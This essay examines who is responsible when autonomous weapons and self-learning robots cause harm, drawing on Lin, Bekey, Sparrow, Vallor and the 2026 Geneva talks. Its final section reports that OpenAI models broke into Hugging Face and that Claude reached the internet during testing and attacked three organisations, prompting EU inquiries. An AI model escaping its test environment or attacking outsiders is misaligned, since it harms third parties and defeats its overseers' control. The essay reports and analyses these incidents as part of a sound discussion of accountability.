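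The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the laws of war. The directive also requires realistic testing, and more testing after changes to a system.

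The directive gives duties to several of the people on the 2009 list, so it fits the warning about oversimplification better than it fits the rule that the commander is to blame. It does not require a human to approve each attack. Lin and colleagues were also willing to consider relaxing the general demand for human "eyes on target". They noted that the Phalanx, a naval gun system that shoots down incoming missiles, already made attack decisions without human approval, and they suggested that a well-tested target-identification program might replace human eyes. If it did, the engineers who wrote it would be doing part of a soldier's work and should bear some of the soldier's responsibility.

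It is not always clear which weapons such rules cover. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Sparrow pursued his objection through arms control. In 2009 he, Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Jürgen Altmann founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, according to Royakkers and Olsthoorn. At the committee's workshop in Berlin the next year, a large majority signed a statement saying that a human must be personally responsible and legally accountable for every decision to use force in war.

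In 2019 the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed a similar but non-binding principle. Under it, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and states should consider this throughout a weapon's life cycle. Lin and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the robots they would allow armies to build. But the principle does not specify which human is responsible, and Sparrow could accept that machines are not accountable and still doubt that it is fair to blame the commander.

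Member states met in Geneva in November 2026 but failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention, which takes decisions by consensus, has 128 parties (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority had initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was also dropped from the draft. Early on 21 November, the states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold, who favours a treaty, points out that this lets either Russia or the United States veto binding rules later. Experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding (日本時事新聞 2026, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*).

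Prosecutors therefore still have to rely on existing law, which fits these cases poorly. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, an officer can be guilty if he knew or should have known that his subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But if Lin and colleagues are right that only moral agents commit crimes and that the robot is just a tool, the robot has committed no crime for its commander to answer for. A prosecutor would instead have to prove that the officer himself committed a crime by using the robot, which usually means proving that he intended the unlawful killing or, in some courts, that he knowingly took an unjustified risk of it.

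## Does responsibility pass to the machine if it can learn?

If a prosecutor cannot show that the commander or anyone else committed a crime, only the robot remains on Lin, Bekey and Abney's list of candidates. In the naval report, Lin and colleagues say it would be hard to blame the machines of 2008, but the case for treating robots as culpable may get stronger as they become more autonomous. They look for models in how the law treats children and corporations.

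### Children and beloved robots

Modern law presupposes that everyone it deals with is a person, but it also has rules for beings who are persons only in some respects. Children can sign contracts only through a parent or guardian, but killing a child is murder, just as killing an adult is. Permanently impaired adults are in a similar position, and someone drugged against his will may be only partly responsible for what he then does. Lin and colleagues call such beings quasi-agents, and they think the law will probably treat some robots this way long before it treats any robot as a full person.

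This comparison does little to make the robot responsible. Being a quasi-agent mostly means having protections and exemptions, and the co-authors point out that courts usually shield children from punishment. If a court gave a robot the same status, anyone it injured would still have to find a person to sue.

Bekey expected robots to gain some protections because people would become fond of them. In the 2010 interview, he said that people grow attached to cars and toys, and would grow more attached to robots as these came to look and sound human. He mentioned stories of US soldiers in Iraq who were so upset at losing a Packbot, a small tracked robot, that they insisted on a ceremony. He said people might spontaneously grant robots some rights, which could become tradition and law. He thought robots were much less likely to demand rights, because that would take a high degree of consciousness,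 and he found the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of such demands "somewhat exaggerated".

In the 2009 chapter, Lin and colleagues asked what would make a robot deserve moral consideration, which might be Kantian autonomy or consciousness and emotions. Bekey's prediction requires none of these because it concerns what people will do, whether or not robots deserve it. Rights of this kind carry no duties, so a law against scrapping a much-loved household robot would not make the robot responsible for injuring a guest, though it might make a dangerous robot harder to remove.

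### Can anyone punish a robot?

Besides their requirement that a criminal be a moral agent, Lin and colleagues see a second obstacle to convicting a robot: it is unclear how anyone could punish a machine. They consider three traditional aims of punishment:

- Retribution makes wrongdoers pay their debt to society, which a robot that is not a moral agent cannot incur.
- Reform corrects a person's moral character. Engineers who change a robot's program are only fixing a fault.
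- Deterrence works when other agents recognise that their own choices resemble those of the person punished. Robots would have to be capable of making that comparison.

The co-authors add that training or learning in artificial intelligence might serve some aspects of reform and deterrence. If a delivery robot knocks down a pensioner, and its manufacturer retrains the software and installs it on 10,000 identical robots, fewer people will get hurt. That is much of what we want from punishment, although the retraining is more like a product recall than a criminal sentence.

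St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018), in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a technical note from the US Army Research Laboratory, explain why retraining a robot is not punishment. A robot doesn't care what happens to it or to anyone else, so rewards and penalties may change its behaviour but cannot hold it to account. They add that if robots were moral agents, updating every copy would mean blaming most of them for something they had not done. In their example, 9,999 robots would be reformed for an accident that one robot caused. They conclude that we must trace responsibility for a robot's behaviour to human beings.

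The law already punishes corporations, which are not human but can own property, sign contracts and be convicted of fraud, criminal negligence or environmental damage. Lin and colleagues say that fines work on corporations because corporations exist to make money. Robots have many purposes, and a court may have no easy or fair way to penalise them. A robot has a body, but pain, imprisonment and death are effective punishments only for a being with the relevant desires and fears. Destroying a robot that has hurt someone would prevent further harm, as putting down a dangerous dog does, but it would not punish anyone. The co-authors leave open whether engineers could one day build a robot that a court could punish.

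They also mention that prosecutors can charge individuals within a corporation, which may be the most important difference between corporations and robots. A corporation has managers who read the judgment, worry about the next one and change how the company behaves, but there are no such people inside a robot. A legislature could require every robot to carry an insurance fund that a court could take money from, but that money would come from the owner or the manufacturer.

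### How a car learns to drive

Learning also makes it harder to hold people responsible, because they may be unable to foresee what the robot will do. In the 2009 chapter, Lin and colleagues argue that designers cannot predict with reasonable certainty what a robot will learn, because if they could, they would just program it that way from the start.

This is slightly too strong, because designers often know what they want but cannot write it down as a rule. An engineer can say that a car should give cyclists room, but she cannot list every pattern in a camera image that means "cyclist", so she trains the car instead. She can predict that it will usually behave well, but not which cyclist it will fail to recognize.

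Vallor and Bekey (2017) write in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots* that a written rule is enough for some driving tasks, such as switching on the indicator 75 metres before a right turn. Traffic as a whole is too varied for rules alone, so engineers also use a neural network, a program made of layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one node affects another.

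The input nodes receive data on road conditions, light, speed, position and destination. Hidden layers respond to patterns in these data, such as a cyclist on the right-hand side of the road. The output nodes then set the steering and the pressure on the accelerator, so the car slows slightly and edges to the left. At first the outputs are poor. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights over many training runs until the car behaves much as a good driver would. Engineers train the network first in simulation, then with a real car in controlled field tests. They may then fine-tune it in ordinary traffic, and Vallor and Bekey give Tesla's Autopilot as an example.

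People choose the algorithm, the training data and the standard the car must meet, but nobody sets the individual weights by hand. An engineer who inspects the weights may find no rule about cyclists that she could check or correct.

### A harm that no programmer introduced

Even a well-trained network occasionally produces a strange output, which Vallor and Bekey call a "rare but virtually ineradicable possibility". Sometimes the cause is an interaction within a large system, as in the Flash Crash of 2010, which they attribute to feedback loops among financial programs. Reliable systems also sometimes fail on their own. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities.

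Testing cannot rule out such failures in a car, because real roads keep producing new combinations of loose dogs, fallen trees and drunk drivers. Vallor and Bekey need to show only that engineers could not be sure they had removed every such failure, and they do not prove that removing them all is impossible.

Vallor and Bekey then pose the hard case of a learning machine that causes a catastrophe no programmer introduced or could specifically have predicted. The only way to prevent it would have been to not let the machine act and learn in society. In a note, they add that, strictly speaking, the machine did not err either. A network does not understand a human goal such as promoting safety, so it cannot be mistaken about how to achieve it. Any mistake is a gap between what the code and weights do and what the programmers wanted.

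Somebody decided to put the machine into use despite the known risk of this kind of accident, and that person has to justify the decision, even if nobody seems to be at fault.

Vallor and Bekey suggest that, ideally, responsible creators would release a learning system only when its failure rate in controlled settings is "markedly lower" than that of the average human doing the same task. If human drivers injure someone once every million kilometres, and a driverless car does so once every four million, then replacing 40 million kilometres of human driving with driverless driving reduces injuries from 40 to 10. That is a strong reason to release the car, but some of the ten people still injured might have been safe among human drivers.

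An average can also hide a danger to a particular group. The car might be excellent on motorways but worse than a human at noticing wheelchairs. Moreover, Vallor and Bekey would measure failures in controlled settings, which are usually simpler than the places where robots work.

Tesla's customers accept the danger in exchange for excitement and convenience, but pedestrians and other drivers have not agreed to it. Vallor and Bekey ask whether a company may impose even a small risk on them without public discussion or oversight by legislators. They also ask whether it should pay the public for taking part in its tests, or whether safer roads in five, ten or twenty years would be enough compensation, though anyone killed before then would not benefit.

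Vallor and Bekey describe a conflict between two ethical theories. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on overall happiness, may accept some deaths today if the technology will save more people later. A Kantian would consider sacrificing those people fundamentally immoral. Vallor and Bekey do not choose between the theories, and they find the same difficulty with a robot medic that improves its skills on earthquake victims.

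### Accountable humans, unnamed

They are firmer about the robot's own responsibility. They argue that humans are "in a deep sense always morally accountable" for what AI systems do because, unlike our children, these systems are the product of deliberate human design. This is a good reply to Sparrow, who compared blaming programmers with blaming the parents of a grown child, because parents do not design their children the way companies design a system, select its training data and sell it.

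But a victim cannot sue "humans" in general. Vallor and Bekey ask who should put safeguards in place against such losses, and they list lawmakers, manufacturers, individual scientists and programmers, consumer groups and insurance companies without picking one. They call for a public conversation about how to distribute the risks and benefits fairly. A year earlier, *Roboethics* (Veruggio, Operto and Bekey, 2016) had described a need for professional guidelines among scientists, manufacturers and users.

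The phrase "always morally accountable" is also unclear. It may mean that the people behind the system must still explain what happened, correct the fault and see that someone helps the injured, even when they are not to blame. On that reading, society can decide who pays without first finding someone to blame, as the new EU product liability directive does for defective products. The phrase cannot sensibly mean "always to blame", because a team that took every reasonable precaution and met the failure-rate condition may deserve no blame for a rare accident.

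### Control without time or explanations

Vallor and Bekey think that because humans are accountable for AI systems, it would be irresponsible to lose meaningful control of them. Meaningful human control is enough oversight to understand, direct and stop what a machine does. Vallor and Bekey describe several pressures that make this control harder to keep.

Supervisors cost money, which reduces the profit from automating a task. They are also too slow for some tasks. A cancer specialist can take time to examine a treatment that a computer recommends, but nobody can approve each steering command while a car is moving. If the system is opaque, supervisors cannot learn what evidence and reasoning led to a decision, so they have little basis for judging it. Some designers have the system report its confidence in each choice so that the supervisor knows when to be more sceptical, but Vallor and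 Bekey still consider opacity a significant barrier to oversight.

They also ask on what grounds a human should overrule a system that has consistently performed better than humans. Overruling it can add more mistakes than it corrects. Suppose a system gets 10 decisions in 10,000 wrong. If its supervisor corrects 8 of these but mistakenly overrules 1% of the 9,990 correct decisions, that adds about 100 new mistakes and brings the total to about 102, roughly ten times as many as before.

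However, a supervisor who never overrules the machine is no safeguard. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians, after the ship's Aegis anti-aircraft system mistook the airliner for a military jet. According to Vallor and Bekey, the operators had ample information to override the identification but failed to do so. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on computers, may have contributed.

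It would usually be unfair to blame a supervisor who had half a second to react and no explanation of what the machine was doing. But other people decided how much oversight there would be, whether by giving her so little time or by running the system with no supervisor at all. They are responsible for that choice even if they could not have stopped the accident once it began.

### What changed after the naval report

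The naval report expressed confidence that fixed goals would keep responsibility with the commander, however much a robot learned about the means. Vallor and Bekey's note on error weakens that confidence. If a network does not understand its goals, fixing them does not guarantee how it will behave, so a robot with a permanent rule against attacking civilians could still kill farmers carrying irrigation pipes.

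Neither text places the blame on the machine. The naval report holds the commander responsible, with narrow exceptions, while Vallor and Bekey hold humans in general accountable without specifying which individuals.

This is poor evidence that Bekey changed his mind. He had a different co-author in 2017, and they wrote mostly about civilian machines, which have no commander. The problem of prediction also wasn't new to him. The naval report already calls the question of proper care and foreseeable risk "a deep and vexing problem", and Bekey raised it himself in the 2010 interview. Co-authors also need not agree on everything. Vallor and Bekey mention in another note that they disagree about whether computer science is a genuine science or a branch of engineering.

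### Two developers under scrutiny in Brussels

A recent European case involves AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. They have no bodies, so they are not robots by Bekey's definition, but Vallor and Bekey's hard case also covers other artificial agents. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

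The Commission is investigating the developers. The EU's AI Act requires them to reduce risks, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. If so, the central issue would be how carefully each company assessed the danger, rather than whether anyone predicted these particular attacks.

However, the Act exempts research. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether it applies, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from tests. Vallor and Bekey's condition for release relies on controlled testing to show that a system is safe enough for the outside world, but in these incidents the systems harmed outsiders during the testing itself. A fine would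 penalise the developers but not compensate the organisations their agents attacked.
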